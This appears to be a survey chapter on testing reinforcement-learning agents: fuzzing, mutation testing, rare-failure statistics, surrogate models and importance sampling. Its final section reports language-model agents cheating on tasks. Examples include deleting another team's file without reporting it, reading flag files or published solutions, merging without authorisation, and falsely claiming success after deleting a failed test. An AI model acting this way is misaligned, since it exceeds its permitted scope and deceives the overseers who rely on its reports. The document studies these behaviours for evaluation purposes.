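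Speed also explains much of random testing's success on the two simpler tasks. In Mountain Car, random testing ran about 627,000 episodes in 12 hours, while CureFuzz ran about 86,000 and stopped within four hours because it had used up its starts. CureFuzz's episodes failed slightly more often (1.2 percent against 0.9), but not nearly enough to make up for running so many fewer. Such a result depends on how long an episode takes to simulate. In CARLA, where simulation is slow, every method ran roughly 2,000 episodes, and choosing them well mattered more. However, the driving results varied a great deal. The standard deviation of MDPFuzz's count was 55 percent of its average.

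The clustering results support the objection to counting failures. In driving, MDPFuzz found nearly twice as many failures as random testing, but its failures formed only two clusters, while those from random testing formed about six. Two is probably the lowest possible score, because the method sets the number of clusters by how well they separate, which cannot be measured with only one cluster. A score of two therefore means that the failures did not divide clearly into more kinds, and many of the scores in the table are two.

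Varied starts did not guarantee varied behavior from the agent. On the walker, SeqDivFuzz's failing starts formed 8 clusters, the most of any method, but their trajectories formed only 2. QDFuzz's failing starts formed 2 clusters, and their trajectories formed 16.4. Different methods also almost never found failures from the same starts, which is an argument for using several.

The evaluation then tested whether varied failures are more useful for repair. It trained the walker further on each method's failures, using the same number of steps from failed episodes each time, and tested the result with all six methods. SeqDivFuzz had found by far the fewest failures, but after training on them the walker failed less often under every method, by between 2 and 80 percent. Training on QDFuzz's failures reduced the number that QDFuzz could find by 41.5 percent, but random testing then found 15 percent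 more failures than before. Developers who repeat only the test that supplied the training data could therefore mistake a worse agent for a better one. These results come from one agent on one task, and variety does not neatly explain SeqDivFuzz's success, because its failures were varied in their starts but not in their trajectories.

### Planting faults in the training program

Coverage measures require the tester to decide in advance what the tests should reach. Mutation testing measures adequacy without that decision. In ordinary software, the tester makes a small change to a correct program, which produces a mutant, and runs the tests on it. The tests "kill" the mutant if at least one of them fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill:

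$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{mutants created}} .$$

The faulty version of `must_brake`, for example, is a mutant of the correct one. The two tests that achieved full coverage do not kill it, but the third test does.

An agent's decisions are not written as lines of code, so testers usually plant the fault in the program that trains it. They might stop training too early, or change how strongly the agent discounts later rewards. They then train an agent with the changed program and check whether the tests distinguish it from a properly trained one.

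*μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) describes *RLMutation*, a tool by Tambon and colleagues that plants faults at three levels. Some faults corrupt what the agent observes, as a broken sensor would. Others are programming mistakes in the learning algorithm, such as failing to mark the end of an episode. The rest change the policy network, for example its number of layers. RLMutation also combines faults, but it excludes faults that every test environment detects even when they are planted individually, because those are too easy to be informative.

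Thomas and colleagues objected that many planted faults did not resemble the mistakes developers make, especially those who use a ready-made learning library instead of writing the algorithm themselves. They collected 2,787 items from GitHub and question-and-answer sites and classified the real faults they found. These include training for too few episodes, always starting from the same state, rewarding the agent too rarely, and forcing a policy to act deterministically after training it to act at random. The faults were difficult to classify, and agreement between pairs of raters rose from 0.55 before discussion to 0.93 afterwards, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Thomas and colleagues derived 15 kinds of mutation from these faults and built eight of them into their tool, muPRL.

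### Why one mutant agent is not enough

One failed test is enough to kill a mutant of `must_brake`, because the correct version always passes. But even a correctly trained agent fails some tests. Training is also random, so running the same program with different seeds gives different agents. Thomas and colleagues criticise earlier work by Lu and colleagues for deciding from a single run whether the tests had killed a mutant.

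Suppose correctly trained agents fail 10 percent of the test episodes on average and mutants fail 15 percent. Within each group, the measured failure rate varies from agent to agent with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If the rates are normally distributed, two correctly trained agents will differ by at least 5 points about 38 percent of the time, so a difference of that size between one correctly trained agent and one mutant is weak evidence that the mutation caused it. In about one in five such comparisons, the mutant will fail no more often than the correctly trained agent.

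With ten agents in each group, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

$$4 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{10}+\tfrac{1}{10}} \approx 1.8 \text{ points},$$

so a difference of 5 points is 2.8 standard errors and would seldom arise by chance. The number of episodes matters as well. If each agent runs 100 randomly chosen episodes and fails 10 percent of them, chance in the choice of episodes alone gives a standard deviation of 3 points. Running more episodes reduces that part of the variation, but only training more agents shows how much the training itself varies.

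If every starting state is so easy that correct agents and mutants both pass, better statistics cannot separate the two groups, however many agents there are, and the low mutation score correctly indicates that the tests are inadequate. A mutant can also survive because its fault did no harm. Training with a slightly wrong setting may still produce a good agent, and no test should kill that mutant.

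Thomas and colleagues evaluated muPRL on Cart-Pole, parking, Lunar Lander and the humanoid robot, with agents from four learning algorithms. Its mutants distinguished strong generators of test scenarios from weak ones and were substantially more sensitive to test quality than RLMutation's. Much of this improvement came from the kinds of fault that were new in their classification. These results are direct evidence that the measure responds to test quality. Studies of neuron coverage and of MDPFuzz's mixture models mostly failed to find such evidence for those measures.

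Mutation testing still only provides evidence about planted faults. A mistake in the training program tends to affect the agent's behaviour in many situations, whereas a properly trained agent may fail from only a few starting states. Tests that easily separate two groups of agents by their average failure rates could miss those states.

Mutation testing also takes far more computing than any coverage measure, because each mutant requires training a new group of agents. This is manageable for Cart-Pole. But the CARLA driving agent that Pang and colleagues tested took 57 days to train, so training ten correct agents and ten copies of a single mutant one after another would take 1,140 days, or just over three years.

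## Finding rare failures and estimating how often they occur

Testing a finished agent requires no training, but each pass-or-fail result takes a full episode. A classifier can label thousands of pictures in the time a simulator needs for one drive. Because a good agent passes nearly all of its drives, most of the testing time is spent on episodes without failures.

### How many episodes a tester needs

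If an agent fails in a fraction p of its episodes, and the episodes are independent, the first failure takes 1/p episodes on average, or 200 episodes at a failure rate of 0.5 percent. The wait varies a lot. Half of testers would see a failure within 139 episodes, but one in twenty would still have seen none after nearly 600.

Well-trained agents can be much more reliable than this. Lin and colleagues trained agents for four tasks, and the agents failed in 56 to 226 of 100,000 random episodes, or about once in every 440 to 1,800. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained simulated humanoid robots to stand, and the typical robot fell once in about 110,000 episodes. A tester would need to run about 330,000 random episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall, more episodes than the robot's whole training took.

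Showing that failures are rare takes even longer than finding one. If the failure rate is p, the chance that n independent episodes all pass is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, a tester needs so many clean episodes that an agent with a rate of 0.1 percent or more would produce them at most 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-0.001)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} = \frac{-2.9957}{-0.0010005} \approx 2{,}994.2 .$$

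To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent fails in at most 0.1 percent of episodes, a tester needs 2,995 episodes without a failure. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the same number, along with 299 for a limit of 1 percent and 29 for a limit of 10 percent. At 30 seconds per episode, 2,995 episodes take 25 hours, and a limit of 0.001 percent would take about 104 days. If one episode fails, the tester needs about 4,740 episodes in total to support the 0.1 percent limit.

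The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so after n episodes without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the classic warning that seeing no events does not mean there is no risk. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if a language model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times, a test of 313 prompts has a 73 percent chance of finding nothing.

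Uesato and colleagues give the example of a carmaker that must show its car causes fewer than one accident per 100 million miles. They say this takes at least 100 million miles of driving, and by the rule of three it takes 300 million. If each episode fails with probability p, their formula gives a tester who runs 2/p episodes an $e^{-2}$, or 13.5 percent, chance of seeing no failure, although they say the chance is better than even.

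As *R-BED* points out, this arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which the system will operate. Running a deterministic policy 3,000 times from the same Cart-Pole starting state gives the same result each time, so it counts as one test. Results from 3,000 drives on dry roads can't be used to estimate how often a car will fail in rain.

### When the return gives no guidance

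Search methods use earlier results to choose the next starting state, with the aim of finding failures in fewer episodes. Many of them change the starting state and keep the change if it lowers the return. This helps only if the return falls as the agent gets closer to failing. For an agent that nearly always succeeds, the return may not fall at all. In Cart-Pole, every passing episode earns 500, so the return can't guide the search until the search happens to find a failure.

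Lin and colleagues measured how many tests each method needed to find its first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions:

| Method | Cart-Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| MAP-Elites | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |

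The three methods that use the return (MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and MAP-Elites) needed at least three times as many tests as random testing in Cart-Pole. In Lunar Lander, the return was misleading because some starts in the middle of the range had low returns even though the spacecraft landed safely. In Mountain Car, low-return starts surrounded the failures, and MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests, not counting the 2,000 passing episodes it needed before it began. At this agent's failure rate of 0.056 percent, 2,000 random episodes would include about one failure.

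Prior Random Testing, Lin and colleagues' own method, chooses tests using a person's judgement of which starting states are hardest, not the return. In Cart-Pole, the hardest starts have the cart far from the centre and moving fast. In Mountain Car, the hardest start is at rest near the bottom of the valley. The method tests the hard region first, then spreads its tests evenly over the rest.

To do this, it works on one number of the configuration at a time and looks for the widest gap between existing tests. In Lin and colleagues' example, a number can range from 0 to 1, and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The middle of the widest gap, 0.5, is 0.2 away from the nearest test, but the end of the range, 1, is 0.3 away, so the next test goes close to 1 and the one after that close to 0.5. It therefore tends to test the ends of ranges first, which suits tasks where the extremes are hard.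 For Mountain Car, the researchers rearranged the range so that the middle was tested first.

The method needed between 58 and 87 percent fewer tests than random testing. Its lead over CureFuzz and MAP-Elites on the humanoid could be due to chance. In Mountain Car, the failures lay slightly to the right of where they were judged to be, but the method still came second.

These results depend on how well someone can guess where an agent will fail. Lin and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms on each of three tasks, and most failures clustered in the regions they had expected. Other failures were isolated and far from those regions, and only evenly spread tests could find them. Spreading tests evenly is hard when there are many dimensions. The humanoid's starting state has 47 numbers, so testing every combination of just their minimum and maximum values would take $2^{47}$ episodes,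 or about 140 trillion. The measure also stops at the first failure, so it does not show how well the method finds later ones.

### Predicting failure from the states an episode visits

Zolfagharian and colleagues keep the return as a guide in their tool STARLA and add two others. One is the agent's certainty, measured as the average gap between the probabilities of its chosen action and its second choice. When the gap is small, a slight change in what the agent observes may change its action. The other guide is a prediction of whether the episode contains a failure.

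To make that prediction, STARLA first groups states that look alike to the agent. It divides each Q-value by a number d and rounds the result up to a whole number:

$$k_a(s) = \lceil Q(s,a)/d \rceil .$$

Two states belong to the same group, or abstract state, if they have the same $k_a$ for every action a.

Suppose d is 1, and the agent's Q-values in one Cart-Pole state are 41.2 for pushing left and 43.7 for pushing right. These round up to 42 and 44. A state with values of 41.9 and 43.1 is in the same group, but one with 41.9 and 44.1 is not, because 44.1 rounds up to 45. Two states in the same group may have quite different cart and pole positions, but the agent expects about the same return from a given action in both.

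STARLA then represents each episode as a list with one entry per group, which is 1 if the episode visited that group and 0 if it didn't. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learns to predict failure from these lists. Its accuracy depends heavily on d. With d at 0.005, about 250,000 Cart-Pole states fell into 195,073 groups and the predictions were 63 percent accurate, slightly worse than calling every episode a pass. With d at 1, there were 1,035 groups and accuracy was 97 percent, but with d at 100, there were only four groups and accuracy fell to 77 percent.

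The list covers the whole episode, including its last states, so part of the forest's 97 percent may come from recognising a cart that is already at the edge of the track.

STARLA searches with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising candidates. It begins with 1,500 episodes from random starts. It joins pieces of different episodes where both visited the same group of states, and it slightly alters single states. After at most ten generations, STARLA runs the resulting episodes and keeps those that the agent actually carries out and in which it fails.

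Over the same number of episodes, STARLA found an average of 2,367 failures in Cart-Pole, compared with 1,789 for random testing, and 466 compared with 390 in Mountain Car. If the 1,500 initial episodes count towards both totals, its lead falls from 32 to 25 percent in Cart-Pole and from 19 to 11 percent in Mountain Car.

However, these failures were common. With random starts, the agents failed in about 33 percent of Cart-Pole episodes and 13 percent of Mountain Car episodes, so a tester would have seen a failure within the first ten or so episodes. Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge this and expect far fewer failures in real agents. If the rate were 0.1 percent, the 1,500 initial episodes would contain only one or two failures, and the random forest would have to learn almost entirely from episodes recorded during training.

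STARLA's results may be more useful for explaining failures. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained simple decision trees on the failed episodes to extract rules about which groups of states lead to failure. One rule describes a cart near the right edge of the track with its pole leaning steeply to the right. The agent can keep the pole up only by pushing right, which sends the cart off the track. The Cart-Pole rules had a median precision of nearly 99 percent, so almost every episode they flagged was a failure.

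### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

An agent that now fails once in 110,000 episodes failed much more often while it was learning. Uesato and colleagues use those earlier failures to train a surrogate model that estimates the probability of failure from a starting configuration. To find a failure in the finished agent, they draw 1,000 or 10,000 random starting configurations, run the agent only from the one with the highest estimate, and repeat until the agent fails.

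They tested this on two tasks, with five agents each. In the first, a car had to drive round a track without hitting a wall. The second was the standing humanoid. The median numbers of episodes to the first failure were:

| Task | Random testing | Surrogate model |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

Running time fell by less because the surrogate model has to be trained. For the humanoid, the expected time fell from 77 hours to 76 minutes, 70 of which were spent training the model.

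The surrogate model's estimates can be far too high and still be useful. Suppose an early agent fails on one in 10 sharp bends and one in 100 gentle ones, and the finished agent fails 1,000 times less often on both. The model will overestimate both probabilities, but it will still rank sharp bends above gentle ones. The search uses only this ranking. The ranking does not help if the finished agent has learned to take sharp bends and fails for some other reason. Uesato and colleagues say that the method does not work if the later failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

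Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, also train a surrogate model on the log of training episodes. Their tool, Indago, repeatedly alters a start to raise the predicted probability of failure, instead of ranking random starts. At each step, it calculates how strongly each number in the configuration affects the prediction and changes the one with the largest effect. In a parking task, that might mean turning the car further away from its slot. The search can begin from random starts or from starts where the agent failed during training.

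Each method proposed 100 configurations for the finished agent. The table shows the average number that led to failure, with Indago starting from logged failures:

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ranking random starts (Uesato and colleagues) | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago, changing one start at a time | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

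Biagiola and Tonella recommend the version that changes one start at a time, even though it found fewer failures, because its failures were more varied. They also trained the agents further on the failures each method found. The agents learned to pass all of them, so the failures had been avoidable.

Indago's surrogate models were poor predictors. In parking, only 24 percent of the configurations that the model flagged had led to failure, and it flagged only 17 percent of all the configurations that had led to failure. Such a model can still help a search, because a success rate of about one in four is far above that of random testing. The humanoid's model had the best scores of the three, yet Indago found the fewest failures there. This may be because the scores measured how well the model predicted failures in the log, rather than failures of the finished agent.

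### Outcomes that belong to an earlier agent

Each outcome in a training log reflects the agent at that point in training. The agent may have failed because it had not yet learned the task or because the training algorithm made it try random actions, and the finished agent may succeed easily from the same start. *DreamTest* calls such outcomes stale labels, and its reruns of logged configurations show how common they are.

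In the parking task, the failure rate fell from 2.6 to 1.4 percent when the logged configurations were rerun with the finished agent. The agent passed 71 of the roughly 118 configurations logged as failures, but failed 20 that were logged as passes. Those 20 made up nearly a third of its current failures, and a surrogate model trained on the log would have learned to predict that they were safe.

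In DonkeyCar, the failure rate rose from 11.5 to 12.8 percent, which would not happen if the agent only improved with training. The agent may have become worse on certain roads, or chance may have changed some of the verdicts.

To reduce the problem, Biagiola and Tonella discard the early part of the log, and Zolfagharian and colleagues choose later episodes more often. Uesato and colleagues give the surrogate model each episode's age and the amount of randomness in the agent's actions as inputs, so that it can learn how failures change during training. Rerunning part of the log is the most direct remedy, but it uses up episodes.

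Old failures can also inflate a search's results, because a search that starts from logged failures may return one of them unchanged or nearly so. Earlier evaluations counted such repeats as failures the search had found. In one DonkeyCar experiment with a genetic algorithm, *DreamTest* found that 33.0 of 36.8 failures were exact repeats. Indago's 42 DonkeyCar failures may also include repeats. When Biagiola and Tonella reran logged failures in parking without searching, 31 of 100 configurations still led to failure, more than either version of Indago found.

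A log from a very reliable agent, by contrast, contains too few failures. Biagiola and Tonella trained a second set of agents on easier versions of the tasks, which left only 17 usable failures in the parking log and 13 in the DonkeyCar log. They replaced the pass-or-fail outcomes with graded ones, such as how far the car had strayed from the centre of the road, so that near-failures also provided information. This raised the average number of failures Indago found from 3 to 10 in DonkeyCar and from 3 to 12 in the humanoid task, but the average stayed at 3 in parking.

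### Imagining the episode

The surrogate models described so far make a prediction directly from a starting configuration, without modelling the steps in between. *DreamTest* uses a world model, a network that learns from the log how each step leads to the next. Given a configuration, it predicts the agent's first action, then what the agent will observe, then its next action, and so on. At every step it also estimates the probability that the episode ends there and, if it does, the probability that it ends in failure.

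The score for a configuration combines these two estimates. Suppose the model gives a 10 percent chance that a drive ends at the first step and, if it continues, a 50 percent chance that it ends at the second. Otherwise it ends at the third. The chances of ending at each step are then 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If the predicted probabilities of failure at those steps are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1, the score is

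$$0.10 \times 0.2 + 0.45 \times 0.8 + 0.45 \times 0.1 = 0.425 .$$

The final score is an average over several imagined episodes, because the world model includes chance.

*DreamTest* compared its world model with five simpler surrogate models, pairing each with up to three search methods. Each combination proposed 50 configurations. A failure counted only if the log did not already contain it as a failure. These are the averages for the best combinations, each using ten surrogate models together:

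| Surrogate model | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best simpler model | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| World model | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |

The difference on the humanoid was not statistically significant. Random testing found fewer than one failure in parking and DonkeyCar and at most four on the humanoid. INDAGO-Nexus, a search method by Bartlett and colleagues that seeks variety, found 5.7 failures in parking, the only task its published code supports.

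Another experiment tested whether the benefit came from predicting each episode step by step. It kept everything the world model had learned but predicted failure directly from the configuration. In DonkeyCar, this more than halved the quality of the ranking, from 0.393 to 0.177 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In parking, it fell from 0.156 to 0.121. On the humanoid, it hardly changed, probably because the robot's initial posture and speed largely determine whether it falls. Whether a car leaves the road depends more on how it handles successive bends, which is hard to predict from a list of them.

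The imagined episodes are approximate, and their errors grow with each step. An imagined DonkeyCar sometimes keeps driving past the point where the real one would have crashed. The simulator still determines whether an episode fails, so a bad prediction wastes an episode but does not produce a false failure. The added computing time is modest, at 20 minutes to an hour to train one world model and about 30 seconds to rank 3,000 configurations.

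### Why a search does not give a failure rate

Indago's genetic algorithm found 42 failures among 100 DonkeyCar configurations, while random testing of the same agent found about one in 100. The 42 percent figure does not estimate how often the agent fails, because the algorithm selected roads where failure was predicted. Similarly, 2,995 consecutive passes from a search do not show that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent, because the search may have missed the configurations where the agent fails.

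A tester can estimate the rate from deliberately difficult tests by using importance sampling. This means choosing some kinds of start more often than they would occur in use and then giving each result a weight to correct for it. If a start x has probability $p(x)$ in use and $q(x)$ in the test, the estimated failure rate from n episodes is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, C_i ,$$

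where $C_i$ is 1 if episode i failed and 0 if it passed. If the test includes a kind of start ten times too often, each failure from it counts as a tenth.

Suppose 1 percent of a car's drives begin on an icy road, and the agent fails 20 percent of those and none of the others. Its true failure rate is 0.2 percent. A tester runs 1,000 drives, half of them icy:

| Road | Share in use | Share in test | Weight | Drives | Failures | Weighted failures |
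|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 500 | 100 | 2 |
| Other | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The raw failure rate is 10 percent, but weighting corrects it to 2/1,000, or 0.2 percent. A random sample of 1,000 drives would contain about two failures, so its estimate could easily be half or double the true rate. Matching the precision of the weighted test would take about 60,000 random drives.

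Most of this advantage disappears if failures also occur where the tester expects none. Suppose the agent also fails 0.1 percent of drives on other roads. Because these roads make up 99 percent of driving, the true failure rate rises to about 0.3 percent. If the test includes 500 drives on these roads, there is a 61 percent chance that none of them fails, and the estimate will then be around 0.2 percent. If one does fail, its weight of 1.98 raises the estimate to about 0.4 percent. The weighted test is now only as precise as about 1,500 random drives.

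The best choice of tests therefore depends on whether the tester wants to find a failure or estimate the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues state that the quickest way to find a failure is to keep running the start with the highest probability of failure, so here the tester would test only icy roads. They prove that, to estimate the failure rate, the tester should choose each start in proportion to its probability in use times the square root of its probability of failure. In the second version of the example, only about one test drive in eight would then be on an icy road.

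They draw starts at random and run each with a probability equal to the square root of the surrogate model's estimate of its chance of failure. A start with an estimated 4 percent chance of failure has a 20 percent chance of being run, and one with an estimated 1 percent chance of failure has a 10 percent chance. An inaccurate surrogate model makes the estimated failure rate more variable, but the rate is still right on average because the weights depend on these known probabilities, provided the model never assigns a zero chance of failure to a start that can fail.

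The method needed 750 episodes to estimate the driving agent's failure rate to within a factor of three 95 percent of the time, compared with 11,000 for random sampling. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 instead of 510,000. Uesato and colleagues could check these estimates because they had also run millions of random episodes. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than the 198-fold and 3,100-fold reductions for finding a first failure, because estimating the rate requires tests wherever the agent might fail, not just at one weak spot.

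An estimate can still be too low if the surrogate model gives very low scores to starts that lead to failure, because a short test will probably miss them. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the weighted ones and using the estimate from the random tests if several of them end in failure. This at most doubles the number of episodes.

The surrogate models in Indago and *DreamTest* could guide the same kind of sampling, although their scores are not accurate probabilities. A tester would have to select starts at random, with known probabilities, instead of always taking the highest scores, because weighting cannot correct for starts that the search could never have chosen.

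Estimated rates also help a developer decide which version of an agent to keep. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent saved during training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 of them had never failed, so random testing could not rank those 36. Using the weighted method, the researchers picked a version that failed less than a third as often as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability rose and fell during training, so the last version was not the most reliable.

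A failure rate holds only for the mix of starting conditions it was measured on. The fully trained DonkeyCar agent in *DreamTest* failed on 12.8 percent of the logged roads but on fewer than 2 percent of the random ones, presumably because the random roads were easier. To predict how often an agent will fail in use, a tester needs to know which roads it will drive on.

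## Language-model agents that act over many steps

Language models also act as agents, and developers train them partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes a request to open a file or run a command, the surrounding code (the harness) carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. A coding agent that misreads a bug report may open the wrong files and then base its next decisions on their contents. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* reports that runs often exceed 40 steps when agents fix problems in software projects, and that an early misunderstanding can go unnoticed until the agent is stuck in a loop. Like driving agents, these agents shape their own later inputs, so a tester again has to judge the whole run.

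### Finishing the task and breaking a rule

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the security company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams of programmers share. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A check that measures only free space would pass this run.

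The test belongs to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. Each figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
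| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but models with similar scores are harder to rank. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Each score is also an average, so a model that scores 4 percent could be cheating constantly in one scenario or occasionally in all 25.

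A wider check of the final state could have caught the deleted file, if the tester had thought to look for it. Other violations can't be detected from the final state. In many cybersecurity tests, for example, the agent has to break into a practice system to recover a hidden string, called a flag. An agent that finds the flag in a published solution submits the same string as one that broke into the system.

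*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much this matters for 22 models on 23 such tasks. The models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating, so checking only the flag would have overstated their successes by more than half. They cheated by searching the web for solutions and reading flag files from the testing system. Explicit warnings reduced what Kouremetis calls cheat propensity from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, although four models cheated more under some warnings. The evidence for those increases is weak, because the 1,518 recorded runs include only one per model, task and prompt, and one extra case of cheating changes a model's rate by over four percentage points.

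Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to reach a task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the institute tested tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of runs. When questioned, models often failed to admit it.

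Similar cases occur in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2 percent. In one session, an agent updating a project's tests deleted one it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. Running the remaining tests would not reveal the deletion.

### Why checking every step goes too far

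A tester who reads the whole trajectory can catch these violations, but will also see many errors that do no harm. For example, a coding agent may write a faulty line and correct it after a test fails. Rejecting the run for that line would penalise the agent for ordinary debugging.

Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) provide figures in *Skill Coverage* showing that errors in a run are only weakly related to its outcome. They studied skill files, which are reusable written instructions for a kind of work, such as handling spreadsheets. They rewrote the instructions as separate rules, each with a condition and a required action. One rule requires an agent that adds calculated values to a spreadsheet to use formulas instead of typing in the results. A language model then read each run and decided whether each rule's condition had come up and, if so, whether the agent had obeyed the rule.

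The agents obeyed 73.3 percent of the rules that came up in successful runs and 69.5 percent in failed runs. If half of all runs fail, finding that an agent broke a randomly chosen rule raises the probability that the run failed from 50 percent to only about 53 percent. Each task had about 61 rules, and more than half came up in successful runs, so a typical successful run may contain eight to ten violations. A tester who required perfect obedience would therefore reject almost every run.

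Tan and colleagues do not report how many violations the agents later corrected. Some rules may have made no difference to the task, and some violations may be mistakes by the judging model. Its labels matched those of human reviewers in 82 percent of sampled cases, while two humans agreed with each other in 96 percent.

A better verdict treats recoverable errors and forbidden actions differently. With 0 for a pass, as before, a trajectory τ ending in state $s_T$ gets

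$$TC(\tau)=0 \iff \text{goal}(s_T)\ \text{and no step } t \text{ has } \text{forbidden}(s_t,a_t).$$

Writing a faulty line of code is not forbidden, so it counts against the agent only if the line is still there at the end. Deleting another team's file is forbidden and fails the run even if the agent later restores it. Testers of driving agents make the same distinction between a poor return and a functional failure. Someone has to list the forbidden actions, and whether an action is forbidden can depend on earlier events. For example, Zhang found agents merging changes into a project's main version without authorisation, but the same merge would have been acceptable if someone had approved it first.

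### What repeated runs reveal

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. Tan and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness three times on each of 87 tasks, and it succeeded in 53 percent of runs. If it had a 53 percent chance of success on every task, it would pass all three runs on about 15 percent of tasks. If it always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest, it would pass all three on 53 percent.

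Their follow-up experiment gives some idea of which is closer to the truth. They took the tasks each agent had failed in one run, strengthened the wording of the instructions it had ignored, and tried again three times.

| Model and harness | Success over all runs | Success in new attempts at failed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 53% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 53% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenHands | 40% | 16% |
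| GLM 5.1, OpenHands | 38% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, OpenHands | 33% | 7% |

If every task were equally hard for an agent, the two columns would match even without any help. The second column is much lower, which suggests that many failures came from tasks the agent can rarely do. The real gap is probably smaller, because the second column seems to count some failed tasks as unrecovered even though Tan and colleagues did not retry them.

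Repeated runs are therefore most useful on tasks that the agent sometimes completes, and for judging whether it cheats. An agent that cheats in 4 percent of runs on a task has an 82 percent chance of not cheating in any of five attempts.

### Finding the decision that mattered

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes the aim of failure analysis as finding out why an agent failed and when the failure became inevitable. The performance difference lemma would divide the blame exactly among the agent's steps, but it requires the best achievable chance of success after each step, which nobody knows for a long coding task. The records are also hard to read through because a single run can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes).

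Tan and colleagues retried failed tasks to find out which ignored instructions had mattered. In one failed task, the agent tried to read a document's metadata without first loading the document, as the skill file required. The researchers used a language model as judge a second time, to rate whether each violation had plausibly contributed to the failure. Where it had, they used another prompt to rewrite the skill file so that it emphasised the neglected instruction without adding a solution. Averaged over the five combinations of model and harness, 16.0 percent of the retries succeeded.

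This is only an upper estimate of how often the emphasis helped, because the experiment did not also retry the failed tasks with the original files for comparison. An agent that fails a task once may succeed next time by luck. Averaging three attempts gives a steadier result but does not remove this effect. Gao and colleagues applied random corrections to a car's plans as a control. A similar control here would be to emphasise an instruction that the agent had already obeyed.

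The results suggest that most ignored instructions were not decisive on their own. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the agent obeyed 44 percent of the emphasised rules that came up again, but only 7 percent of the new attempts succeeded. The method attributes a failure to an instruction instead of a particular step, so it cannot identify a bad decision that broke no written rule.

### Open-ended tasks and uncertain verdicts

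A tester can choose a starting state for Cart-Pole by drawing four numbers from a stated range. A coding agent's starting configuration includes the wording of the request, every file in the project, the tools and possibly the whole web. These have no agreed range, so testers cannot divide the starting configurations into a grid or say how likely each one is in use. They write scenarios instead, and the rates they measure depend heavily on how they write them. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1 percent of passes and cites an earlier study of a cybersecurity benchmark that found it in 3.4 percent. Differences in the models, the tasks, web access or the auditors' standards could have contributed to the gap.

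Importance sampling cannot turn such results into a failure rate for everyday use, because calculating the weights requires knowing how often each start occurs in that use. Samples of real work, like Zhang's, avoid this problem for the users they include, but they contain few examples of rare failures, and a tester cannot easily rerun them.

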